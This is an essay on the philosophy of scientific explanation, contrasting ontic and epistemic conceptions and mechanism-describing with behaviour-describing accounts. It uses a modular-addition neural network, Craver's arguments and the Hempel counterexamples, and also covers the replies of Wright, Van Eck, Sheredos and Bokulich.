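# Ontic and Epistemic Explanation of Machine-Learning Systems

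## Two things "explanation" can mean

Explanations of machine-learning systems fall into two broad kinds. Some describe the process inside a system that produces its behaviour. Others reproduce, predict or make sense of the behaviour without describing that process. Machine-learning researchers sometimes call the first kind "ontic" and the second "epistemic", terms borrowed from the philosophy of science. Philosophers mostly use these terms in a dispute over whether an explanation is a thing in the world or somebody's representation of that thing. The two uses overlap but are not the same, so an argument that settles a question in one sense may not settle anything in the other.

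### A rule and the steps behind it

Most machine-learning systems in wide use today are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another in stages. Each stage multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with the input.

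An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that we can know this task and still know little about how a model carries it out.

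Researchers can read every weight of a network, record every activation and repeat any calculation exactly, and still not know how the network does what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move each atom at will, but would not understand the weather from that alone. People call networks "black boxes" because the causes of their behaviour seem opaque, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts it. Interpretability research tries to make networks intelligible. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal computations by which a trained network produces its outputs.

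A small example illustrates the contrast. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 55 and 71 the right answer is 13, because their sum is 126, which is 13 more than 113. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after around 10,000 passes through those examples the network got nearly all the other pairs right too.

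One way to explain why the network answered 13 is to say that it adds the inputs and takes the remainder. This rule is easy to learn and predicts the network's answer for almost every pair of inputs. But it doesn't describe how the network computes the answer, and the steps that Nanda and colleagues found are unlike the arithmetic taught in school.

The network begins by turning each number into a position on a circle, much as a clock turns an hour into the direction of a hand. It represents the number a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Counting up by 113 therefore brings the hand back exactly to where it started. Next the network combines the two positions by the identities

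cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

which amounts to turning the first hand further by the angle of the second. Full turns leave no trace on a circle, and this takes care of the remainder. Then the network scores every candidate answer c from 0 to 112 by cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. It does all this with five values of k at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. The five waves all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

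The evidence for these steps comes from inside the network. Its weights and activations have the periodic pattern that the account predicts. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

They could not have learned any of this from the remainder rule, because a network that works quite differently inside could also obey it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports such a case, for addition with remainders after division by 59. A network of one design turned hands on a circle, as described above. A network of another design also placed its inputs on a circle but then followed a different procedure. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the "clock" networks add the two angles, while the "pizza" networks add the two positions themselves, coordinate by coordinate. Whether these count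 as two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for such networks. The remainder rule cannot help decide the question, because all these networks obey it.

Philosophers call what someone wants to explain the explanandum, and what explains it the explanans. In the addition example, the explanandum is the network's answers, and the explanans could be either the rule or the account of the turning hands. Only the account describes a mechanism. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Illari (2013) uses "mechanism" to mean a set of parts and activities whose organisation makes them responsible for a phenomenon. In a network, the parts might be single units, patterns of activation across many units, or groups of components that work together.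 In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers differ over which of these to treat as the mechanism, and recommend that they treat the choice as a hypothesis to test.

### Four uses of "explain"

The rule and the account of the turning hands are both pieces of writing. But it is also natural to say that the turning itself, the calculation that goes on in the computer, explains the answer 13. English allows this, and the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver has sorted out the ambiguity. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, takes as his example the action potential, the brief electrical pulse by which a nerve cell sends a signal. Jon is a neuroscience teacher. Slightly shortened, the four sentences are:

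- Jon explains the action potential.
- The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains the action potential.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model explains the action potential.
- Jon's mental representation of the mechanism explains the action potential.

The subject of the first sentence is a person, and the subject of the second is a process in the world. The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a set of equations relating the voltage across the membrane to how easily ions pass through it. Craver counts it as a text, along with books, diagrams and lectures. He admits that the last sentence is a little strained, and most people would speak of Jon's understanding instead.

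Craver tests for the ambiguity by joining two subjects to the same verb. "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" sounds like a joke, because Jon explains by telling people about the electrical pulse in a nerve cell, while the ions explain by producing it. "The flow of ions and the Hodgkin–Huxley model explain the action potential" fails in the same way, because an equation is neither a cause nor a component of the pulse. Joining the model with Jon's mental picture sounds more natural, perhaps because many people think of mental representations as a sort of text in the head. Craver adds that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ambiguity because it carries the idea of making something clear, which suggests a speaker or a text.

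The person, the text and the mental picture all depend on somebody who thinks or communicates, but the ions would produce the same pulses if nobody had ever studied a nerve cell. This is why it makes sense to say that a phenomenon has an explanation that no one has found yet. Likewise, the addition network was already using rotations to add numbers before Nanda and colleagues analyzed it.

Jon can also fail in more than one way. He might lecture clearly on the theory that black holes inside the cell produce the action potential, and his students might follow every word, but what he tells them about the cell would be false. Or he might describe the ions accurately to students who lack the background to understand him.

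### What an explanation is and what makes one good

Craver's ambiguity and Jon's failures raise separate questions. In *The Nature and Norms of Scientific Explanation*, Peña and Wright (2023) distinguish the debate about the nature of explanation (what sort of thing an explanation is) from the debate about its norms (what makes one explanation better than another). The terms "ontic" and "epistemic" appear in both debates.

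The ontic conception holds that an explanation is whatever in the world produces or underlies the phenomenon, whether or not anyone describes it. On this view, the flow of ions is the explanation, and Jon's lecture reports it. The epistemic conception holds that an explanation is a representation, such as an argument, a model or a text, that gives someone knowledge of why the phenomenon occurs. Jon's lecture about the ions may then itself be the explanation. Craver defends the ontic conception on the ground that we judge lectures and models by whether they describe the ions correctly. His opponents reply that only representations explain anything. *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth* (Bokulich 2016) notes that Wesley Salmon, from whom both camps took the distinction, found it acceptable to say either that explanations exist in the world or that they report facts about it.

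The question of norms is about what instructions people should follow when they build explanations. Kästner and Haueis (2019), in *Discovering Patterns*, give two, "Get the causal structure right!" and "Increase intelligibility!" Philosophers usually call the demand for accuracy and completeness ontic and the demand for intelligibility epistemic. Kästner and Haueis trace these labels to the dispute about the nature of explanation. Someone who thinks explanations are mechanisms in the world will naturally want a text to match the mechanism, while someone who thinks they are representations will naturally ask whether they help anyone understand. The questions of nature and norms are still separate, despite the shared labels. Peña and Wright would rather call the "ontic" norms "alethic", meaning related to truth, which would have been less confusing.

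Nanda and colleagues print a diagram that shows the two inputs as rotations and the answer as their combination. The diagram performs no addition, so it is a representation. Someone who holds the epistemic conception can call it an explanation, while a strict adherent of the ontic conception will say that it depicts one. Neither has any reason to deny that it describes the network's mechanism. The remainder rule is also a representation, but it contains nothing about circles or rotations. Knowing that the diagram and the rule are both representations therefore doesn't settle which of them describes what happens in the network.

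William Bechtel, who has written a great deal on explanation in biology, holds the position that the diagram illustrates. He belongs to the epistemic camp, and with Adele Abrahamsen he has argued that diagrams are often better than sentences for representing mechanisms. Illari finds that Bechtel and Craver agree about most of what matters to a working scientist. Both hold that phenomena have mechanisms, and that a mechanistic explanation requires finding and describing the parts, the activities and their organisation. Bechtel denies only that the mechanism itself is ever the explanation. Bokulich concludes more generally that a view of what explanations are is logically independent of a view of how they work, so one can reject the ontic conception and still hold that many explanations work by citing causes.

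Peña and Wright would resist separating the questions too sharply, because they think nobody can sort good explanations from bad without first knowing what explanations are. They may be right about the concept, but their point matters less to someone who has a network and two written accounts of it to choose between. Craver does not count such accounts as explanations in his preferred sense, and Bechtel does, but both judge them by how well they match the mechanism. By that standard the diagram is informative and the rule is not, whether Craver or Bechtel is right about the word "explanation". *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation* (Oleksowicz, 2023) describes a similar shift in much of the philosophical debate over the preceding decade, from what an explanation is to what makes one good.

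### The machine-learning sense

Machine-learning writers who use the words "ontic" and "epistemic" are mostly concerned with what norms explanations should meet, even when they take their definitions from the debate about what explanations are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be ontic, which they first define, as Salmon does, as consisting of real, physical entities. They contrast these with epistemic explanations, which make a phenomenon understandable or predictable and may use abstractions that correspond to nothing real. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), instead requires an explanation to refer to real entities within the model. A rotation inside a network does not refer to anything; only a description can, so the later wording sets a standard for descriptions. It also suits the practice better, since interpretability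 researchers produce text, diagrams and code.

Others make the same distinction without the philosophers' terms. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, object that an interpretation unconnected to a model's internal structure describes "what the model does, not how it is done". A few writers on AI stay close to Salmon. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), a work on explainable AI, defines both kinds of explanation without referring to the inside of a model. An epistemic explanation is an argument that derives the explanandum, while an ontic one fits the explanandum into a pattern by linking it to earlier conditions through general laws.

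Two plainer terms avoid the clash. A mechanism-describing explanation describes the internal parts and steps that produce a system's behaviour. A behaviour-describing explanation reproduces, predicts or makes sense of the system's outputs without describing how the system produces them. Both kinds of explanation are representations, so using these terms does not require choosing between the ontic and epistemic conceptions. Either kind can be true or false. Jon's lecture on black holes is mechanism-describing and entirely wrong, while the remainder rule is behaviour-describing and correct for nearly every pair of numbers anyone could give the network.

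## Why predicting behaviour is not enough to explain it

Someone who knows the remainder rule can answer the question "why 13?" by saying that the inputs were 55 and 71 and that this network always gives the remainder. The leading mid-twentieth-century theory of scientific explanation came close to treating any answer of that form as sufficient. Its failure is the main reason many philosophers now think that an explanation must have something to do with what produces the phenomenon.

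### Explanation as deduction from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room, so its level falls. The mercury then warms and expands much more than the glass did, so its level rises. Some statements in this explanation describe the particular situation, for instance that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how glass conducts heat. Together they logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

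The general pattern is:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (statements of particular conditions)

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)

Therefore E (a description of the phenomenon)

The conditions and laws form the explanans, and E is the explanandum. All of them are sentences, so an explanation is an argument, which makes the theory epistemic. Philosophers call it the deductive-nomological model. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. E must follow deductively from the explanans. The explanans must contain laws that the deduction needs. It must be testable by experiment or observation. The explanans must also be true, not just well supported, because otherwise new evidence could turn a correct explanation into an incorrect one.

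Someone who works through the same argument before the event has made a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction share one logical structure and differ only in whether we already know that the event has happened. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1965) later split this thesis into two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if people had known the explanans in time, and the second is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first and left the second open.

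### Predictions that explain nothing

*The Second Decade (1958-67)*, by Salmon, collects and sorts the counterexamples that critics produced from the late 1950s. The most famous comes from Sylvain Bromberger. A vertical flagpole of height h stands on level ground, and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. Deducing the shadow's length from the pole's height seems to explain it well. But we can also rearrange the equation to h = s tan θ and deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. This deduction uses the same law and meets all four requirements, yet hardly anyone would say that the pole has height h because of its shadow. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, but the requirements don't mention causes.

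So the four requirements are not sufficient. The flagpole also refutes the claim that every prediction could serve as an explanation, if "prediction" means any inference from the known to the unknown, as Salmon takes it to. It may not refute the claim if predictions must be about the future, because the pole is already standing when we work out its height.

The barometer example shows that, even on a narrow interpretation, the claim that predicting something is enough to explain it is false. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply. We can then predict the storm from the reading, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Prediction can also fall short of explanation when the predictor is a cause. Long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the position and phase of the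 moon. The moon does cause them, but the sailors knew only the correlation, so they couldn't explain the tides.

Hempel considered a medical case of the same type. Koplik spots are small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but the spots don't explain it. Hempel replied that "Koplik spots are always followed by measles" may not be a law, since a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. A similar reply could be made about the barometer, since its reading would also fall if someone put it in a chamber and pumped out the air. This reply may preserve the model as stated, but it depends on what would happen if someone produced the spots or the reading another way, which is a question about causes. A defender who rejects every problematic regularity this way is using causal knowledge to decide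 what counts as a law.

In other examples, a correct prediction relies on an irrelevant premise. A man regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. Since no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, we can deduce that he won't, but the pills don't explain why. Salmon notes that technical devices can exclude cases like this one if the laws have no exceptions, and that the problem is worse when the laws are statistical.

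Michael Scriven challenged the other half of Hempel's thesis, that every explanation could have served as a prediction. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a late form of the disease, and only about a quarter of them do. When someone develops it, the untreated syphilis seems to explain it, although the sensible prediction was that the patient wouldn't. Hempel answered that the infection alone doesn't explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain winning the Irish sweepstake. Salmon points out that no deductive explanation can be a counterexample to this half of Hempel's thesis, since the conclusion of a valid argument follows from its premises. He thinks the paresis case does count against it once it covers statistical explanations as well.

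### From expectation to causes

Statistical explanations caused Hempel further trouble. His main example is John Jones, who recovers quickly from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Most such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so Jones's treatment makes his quick recovery very probable. But some strains resist the drug, and if Jones has one of those, adding that fact makes his quick recovery improbable. Both sets of premises can be true, yet they support opposite conclusions, which cannot happen with valid deductions. Hempel responded, roughly, by requiring a statistical explanation to take account of every relevant class to which we know the case belongs. Whether an explanation is acceptable then depends on what people know.

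Hempel's account implies that a being who knew every law and the full state of the world would have no use for statistical explanations, because it could deduce everything. Statistical explanations would exist only because of our ignorance, which is awkward if, as modern physics suggests, some events really are matters of chance. Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's ambiguity*, argued that we should reject an account with this feature, and Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, agreed that Coffa had found something crucial.

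In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon describes how the ontic conception grew out of this dispute. In 1977 Coffa called Hempel's view "epistemic" because it held that a statistical explanation succeeds by making the event probable given our premises. He called the alternative "ontic". It requires an explanation to get the objective probabilities right, whether they are high or low. Peter Railton located the problem in Hempel's idea that laws explain an event by giving us reason to expect it. The decay of a particular radioactive atom, for example, may be improbable even though we know the statistical laws that govern it. Hempel refused to call such an event explained, while Railton thought we should accept the explanation and drop the requirement that the event be expected.

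Salmon extended Coffa's contrast from statistical explanation to explanation in general. He also noticed that Hempel describes explanation in two ways in one long essay. Near the beginning, Hempel says an explanation is an argument that shows why we should have expected the phenomenon. At the end, he says it shows that the phenomenon fits into a "nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon preferred to say that an explanation shows how the phenomenon fits into a causal nexus.

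Moving from expectation to causes takes two steps, which are motivated by different problems. The first step, from expectation to a network of laws, deals with improbable events such as the radioactive decay. It doesn't deal with the barometer example, because the regular connection between readings and storms could itself belong to a network of laws. The second step, from laws to causes, deals with the barometer and flagpole examples. Someone can take the first step without the second, and Railton, who also held the ontic conception, was more willing than Salmon to allow non-causal explanations.

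### Craver's argument

Craver, who distinguished the four uses of "explain", builds a general argument on these failures. He begins by saying that a philosophical theory of explanation should separate explaining from the other things scientists do, such as predicting, describing and measuring, and should separate good explanations from bad ones.

A theory that considers only the form of our representations, for example whether they are valid arguments from general statements, can't identify which ones explain. The deduction of the pole's height from its shadow has the same form as the deduction of the shadow from the height, but only the second explains. Defenders of Hempel's model tried adding formal restrictions, such as requiring that laws not mention particular people, places or times, to exclude generalisations like "all the coins in Goodman's pocket are dimes". But no restriction on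 how we write the laws will exclude the barometer case, because the good cases differ from the bad ones in what produces what in the world. A theory of explanation must therefore include a view about which structures in the world are responsible for phenomena, and Craver concludes that representations convey explanatory information only when they describe those structures.

Craver argues that changing the format of the representation wouldn't help. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that we understand something when it activates a stored prototype in the brain's network of neurons. Craver replies that we can recognise Ike in a crowd this way without explaining anything about him. Ike is a bookie, belongs to a gang, weighs 210 pounds, plays guitar and idolises Johnny Ramone. Thinking of him may bring all of this to mind together. His taste in music might help explain why he plays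 guitar, but it does not explain why he is a bookie. To tell which facts are relevant, we have to know what influences what in Ike's life.

I find no good way around this as a claim about what a theory of explanation must mention.

The argument does not show that every explanation describes a mechanism, because Craver's own list of structures that might explain also includes laws, symmetries and statistical relations. It also does not settle his dispute with Bechtel over whether the structures are themselves the explanations.

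### How an accurate model can fail to explain

Craver lists ways a model can be true and still not explain. One is that it merely describes the phenomenon. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations accurately describe how the membrane's conductance, the ease with which ions cross it, changes during an action potential. But as Hodgkin and Huxley said themselves, the equations don't explain how the membrane produces these changes. To explain that, scientists had to discover channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage. The remainder rule likewise describes very accurately something that still needs explaining.

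Some models predict behaviour without explaining it. If neuron C drives both neurons A and B, we can predict A's activity from B's, although neither affects the other. A model can also predict a cause from its effect. Researchers use brain scans to infer a region's activity from the oxygen in its blood, but the activity explains the change in oxygen, not the reverse.

A model can also be a sketch with gaps. It may be true that memory works by encoding, storage and retrieval, but we learn little from this until someone finds out how and where the brain does each one. Filling the gaps deepens the explanation. Under Hempel's model, this does not count as an improvement, because a sketch that implies the phenomenon is already an explanation, and further detail only lengthens the argument.

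Finally, a model may include irrelevant factors. People with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, but finger colour does not explain the cancer. Likewise, if we add Kepler's laws of planetary motion to the Hodgkin–Huxley model, we can still deduce everything we could before, but we learn nothing more about nerve cells.

A detailed account of parts and activities can avoid all these faults and still be false. The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes gastric ulcers, but doctors once blamed emotional stress, which was a possible cause. Philosophers call an account of how something might work a "how-possibly" model and an account of how it does work a "how-actually" model. We often can't tell from a model's predictions which kind it is. Suppose someone keeps Hodgkin and Huxley's equations and adds that black holes inside the cell change the conductance. This model predicts the same voltages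 as one that adds ion channels instead, so we need evidence about the cell itself to choose between them. Craver allows how-actually models to simplify deliberately, such as by treating the nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder.

Craver and David Kaplan had earlier put much of this into a single requirement for neuroscience, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). The model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M, has two parts:

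- The variables in the model must correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
- The dependencies that the model posits among these variables, which may be mathematical, must correspond to causal relations among the components of that mechanism.

Models that fail this standard only redescribe the phenomenon. Kaplan (2011) applies the same standard to computational models in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*. The opposing view, which Kaplan and Craver call predictivism, is close to Hempel's. Gervais describes it as the view that a model explains by letting us infer a system's future states from regularities and earlier conditions.

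The remainder rule does not satisfy 3M, because it has variables for the two inputs and the answer but none for anything the network computes in between. The account of the turning hands is at least a candidate for satisfying it, since it links the rotations to patterns in the weights and activations.

Not everyone accepts 3M as a condition on all explanations. According to Ross, Kaplan and Craver also claim that models explain better the more relevant detail they include about the mechanism. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015), she analyses a mathematical model that she thinks explains without fitting the mechanist framework. She classes it as a minimal model, one that leaves out most of the detail of the systems it represents. If she is right, 3M is too strict as a general test, though it would still be reasonable for anyone who wants to know how one particular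 system produces its behaviour.

### What happens when conditions change

Craver also has a practical reason for wanting to know the mechanism. He argues that, other things being equal, a model with more relevant detail about what produces a phenomenon will let us answer more questions about how the system behaves in different circumstances, including when someone breaks, changes or rearranges its parts. It also reveals "knobs and levers" we might use to control the system. He grants that someone who already knows the complete relation between a system's inputs and outputs can always contrive a model that fits it. But he thinks we are far more likely to discover that relation if we know something about the mechanism.

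This follows almost directly from 3M when the changes are to the parts. If a model's variables correspond to parts and its dependencies to causal relations, the model has implications for what will happen when a part changes. A model has no such implications if it lacks a variable for that part, and it can mislead if it is built on a mere correlation. For example, someone relying on the correlation between barometer readings and storms might try to prevent a storm by holding up the barometer's needle.

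Predicting how an intact system will respond to new conditions does not always require knowing its mechanism. Sailors predicted the tides without knowing why they occurred, and Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted nerve impulses accurately before anyone had found the ion channels. A correct account of a mechanism might even predict worse than a crude rule, if using it required quantities that nobody could measure. Whether knowing the mechanism improves such predictions is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may vary from system to system.

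The history of the barometer gives Craver some support. Galileo had wondered why a lift pump could not raise water more than about 34 feet. Torricelli proposed that the weight of the surrounding air pushes the water up. Mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so if he was right, the air should support a column of mercury about 34/14 feet high, or just under two and a half feet. The column should also be shorter at high altitude, where there is less air above. Torricelli confirmed the figure for mercury, and Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed the effect of altitude by carrying a barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme. Nobody could have derived either prediction solely from the rule that pumps stop at 34 feet. But Hempel tells this story to show the predictive power of general laws, and Torricelli did rely on the laws of liquids in balance. The example doesn't show how much of the success came from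 the laws and how much from identifying the cause.

A predictivist could accept Craver's claim about prediction and still value mechanisms only as a means to better predictions. So the argument that explanation is a separate achievement from prediction has to rest on examples like the flagpole and the barometer.

The addition network accepts so few pairs of numbers that we can run every one and check the remainder rule against the results, so the account of the turning hands adds almost nothing to our ability to predict its answers. But only that account would lead anyone to expect that removing five particular frequencies would reduce the network's accuracy to chance. Craver's point about discovering the relation between inputs and outputs has more force for a language model, because it accepts far more inputs than anyone could try.

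## The case that explanations are representations

The flagpole and barometer examples count against Hempel's theory but not against the wider epistemic conception, because representations can represent causes. Wright and Van Eck (2018) state this wider conception in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*. They hold that the norms for explaining are the norms for knowing. On this conception, arguments, diagrams, equations and simulations can all explain.

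### What a wrong explanation consists of

Doctors who attributed gastric ulcers to emotional stress were giving a mechanistic explanation, and it was wrong. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out in *Explanation* that someone in this position has appealed to a mechanism, but not to one that operates in nature. The doctors must have been offering a description of a mechanism rather than the mechanism itself, because no such mechanism was producing the ulcers. The researchers who later blamed a bacterium were doing the same thing better, so it would be odd if what they offered were completely different in kind. Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude that explaining always works through representations, which they call models of mechanisms. A correct model accurately describes the relevant aspects of the mechanism in the world.

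Defenders of the ontic conception can reply that a false explanation is no more an explanation than a forged banknote is money. On this view, the doctors thought they had explained ulcers but hadn't. The reply is consistent, but it fits poorly with scientific practice. Scientists spend much of their time comparing rival explanations of one phenomenon, and Wright and Van Eck note that on the ontic conception a phenomenon cannot have competing good and bad explanations. Craver would say that the competitors are texts. In that case, everything that scientists propose, test and reject is a representation, and on the ontic conception the word "explanation" refers to something else.

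Bechtel has also written that mechanisms "do not explain themselves". Hochstein (2023), in *Dimensions of explanation*, illustrates this with a pot of boiling water. Whatever turns the liquid into gas is in the pot, where anyone can point to it. Yet physicists find the change notoriously hard to explain, and they can model it only by treating the water as infinitely large. If the molecules in the pot were the scientific explanation, anyone who boiled water would already have it. Hochstein thinks that every scientific explanation has a communicative, a representational and an ontic dimension, and that each camp, including Bechtel's, has mistaken one of these for the whole.

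### "Explains" as shorthand

The ontic conception draws support from ordinary sentences such as "the flow of ions explains the action potential". Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, argues that these sentences are shorthand for saying that somebody uses a model or description to explain something. On this view, people do the explaining in the literal sense, and we say that a mechanism explains only figuratively, as we say that a car refuses to start or that a virus tricks a cell.

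Wright responds to Craver's test for ambiguity, which joins two subjects to one verb. He admits that "the investigator and the oxygen canisters explained why the plane crashed" sounds wrong, just as Craver's sentence about Jon and the ions does. But the test gives the same result whenever a verb fits one of its subjects only figuratively, so anyone who relied on it alone would find ambiguity everywhere. Wright adds other tests for ambiguity, which "explanation" fails. "That bank is not a bank" can be true of a riverbank, but he finds no comparable way for "that explanation is not an explanation" to be true. He also notes that "explain" cannot replace "cause". A banana peel may cause someone to fall, but nobody says that it may "explain someone to fall".

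These tests are too weak for Wright's argument. Someone who already hears an ontic sense of "explanation" can say that the ions are an explanation in that sense but, because they are not a text, not in another. "Produce" also sounds as bad with the banana peel as "explain" does, although it is plainly a causal verb.

Wright's argument from usefulness is better. He allows that philosophers could introduce an ontic sense of "explanation" as a technical term, but he doubts that it would help anyone, because "cause" and "mechanism" already name the things it would refer to. Giving up the ontic sense would not threaten realism, since Wright agrees with Craver that good causal explanations correctly describe the causal structure of the world.

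### Three arguments and a reply

Wright and Van Eck later offered three arguments meant to refute the ontic conception conclusively, and concluded that the epistemic conception is "more or less the only game in town". Sheredos (2019), whose earlier work they cite with approval, replied in *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation* that all three arguments beg the question.

Wright and Van Eck begin with the argument from language to metaphysics. As they reconstruct it, ontic theorists observe that "explanation" has several senses, then claim that the ontic sense is legitimate, that all the other senses refer to texts, and that texts merely represent the actual explanations. The theorists conclude that actual explanations are things in the world. Wright and Van Eck call this argument invalid because the observation about language doesn't support the claims that follow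 it. People also say that an orbit describes a planet's motion, but nobody infers from this that descriptions exist in outer space.

Wright and Van Eck also try to show that the ordinary sentences are false when read literally. Suppose that the hurricane explains the loss of life, and that the hurricane is the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday. Then the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the loss of life. Following the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, they find this conclusion false and reject the premise that the hurricane explains the loss of life. If explaining were simply a relation between two events, how anyone described them would not matter.

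Sheredos sees nothing wrong with the conclusion. To an ontic theorist, it means that a particular event that a newspaper happened to report was responsible for the deaths. It looks false only to someone who thinks that explanations must make sense to a person, and Ruben's definition does include a person. Sheredos seems right about the hurricane. But he agrees that the ambiguity of a word can't establish the ontic conception, so that part of the argument still holds. It does little to weaken Craver's main case, which relies on examples involving flagpoles and barometers rather than on the word.

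Wright and Van Eck's argument about generality is more fundamental. Ontic theorists illustrate their view with single events, such as an accident explained by ice, whiskey and severed brake cables, or the BP oil spill of 2010, explained by a failed blowout preventer. But scientists mostly want to explain kinds of event, such as heart disease in general rather than Smith's heart disease, and kinds have no causal powers. Wright and Van Eck remark that the class of hammering-events "pounds no nails". The general explanations that scientists mostly want therefore cannot be concrete causes. Salmon himself admitted in 1975 that explanations of particular events seldom have scientific importance.

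Sheredos grants much of this. He argued in 2016 that the ontic conception cannot account for general explanations, such as why typical neurons fire typical action potentials. But scientists also study how a particular neuron fired on a particular occasion, and he thinks the ontic conception may serve well there. Wright and Van Eck assume that an explanation without generality has no scientific interest, which an ontic theorist has no reason to accept. They acknowledge that an ontic theorist could appeal to general causes or to facts instead of single events, but they expect this to create new difficulties. So the argument limits the ontic conception without refuting it. An account of one trained network is hard to place on either side of that limit, because it concerns a single set of weights but has to hold for many inputs and for every copy of the network that anyone runs.

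Their remaining argument is that ontic theorists have already conceded the point. Craver says that ontic explanations are neither good nor bad, but he also wants to say what makes explanations good, which he can do only by talking about texts. Some philosophers therefore restate the ontic conception as an "ontic constraint", which requires a good explanation to accurately represent what is responsible for the phenomenon. Wright and Van Eck answer that only a representation can be accurate, so anyone who accepts the constraint has accepted the epistemic conception. They regard the constraint as close to a truism.

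Sheredos replies that Craver recognises several senses of "explanation", so Craver can say without contradiction that texts are explanations in one sense and are good when they match explanations in another. Sheredos also denies that the constraint is a truism. If the explanations that matter most are general, and nothing concrete corresponds to them, it is far from obvious what makes them accurate. Wright and Van Eck's own argument about generality therefore undercuts their charge of surrender.

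That criticism is fair, but the shift they describe did take place. In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich reports a rough consensus that a mechanistic explanation describes, represents or provides information about a mechanism. Hochstein quotes Povich as saying that Craver's more recent formulation "backs away" from the claim that explanations are structures in the world. Whether this is a defeat or a change of subject, both camps now argue about what makes a representation good.

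### The phenomenon as someone represents it

Bokulich extends the epistemic conception: she holds that the explanandum is a representation too. In her view, scientists explain a phenomenon only as it is represented within a particular research programme. She calls this the "eikonic" conception, from the Greek word for an image.

In *Scientific Explanation*, Potochnik uses vampire bats as an example. Bats that have hunted successfully regurgitate blood for others in their group that have not. The answer to why bats share food concerns the evolution of cooperation, while the answer to why they regurgitate blood concerns their anatomy and physiology. Both questions are about the same behaviour, but the explananda differ because we have described it differently.

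An ontic theorist can accept this and say that the answer still depends on the world, even though people choose the question. Oleksowicz says that Craver and Kaplan now define a complete explanation as all and only the factors relevant to why one outcome occurred rather than a stated alternative. Oleksowicz thinks this definition pushes them towards a non-ontic conception, but it need not, because people can choose the alternative without choosing which factors are relevant.

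Potochnik tries to rebut this reply. Suppose two groups of biologists both ask why bats share food selectively rather than not at all. One group is interested in natural selection and wants to hear that bats that share are less likely to starve because others later share with them. The other wants to know whether parents pass the trait to their offspring through genes or learning. Potochnik insists that both groups have the same explanandum and that each group's explanation explains nothing for the other. It is at least as natural to say that the groups are asking different questions, in which case the ontic theorist's reply still works.

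Bokulich's more radical claim is that a representation can explain even when its users know it is false. In her example, oceanographers explain the tides by the moon's gravitational force, which pulls more strongly on the near side of the earth than on the far side. But according to general relativity there is no such force, only curved spacetime. When Bokulich searched the *Journal of Physical Oceanography*, she found no article on tides that mentioned general relativity. She thinks switching to general relativity would make the oceanographers' explanations worse, because the older theory shows more clearly how the tides depend on the distance of the moon and sun, and makes it easy to include other influences such as water depth and the shape of the coast.

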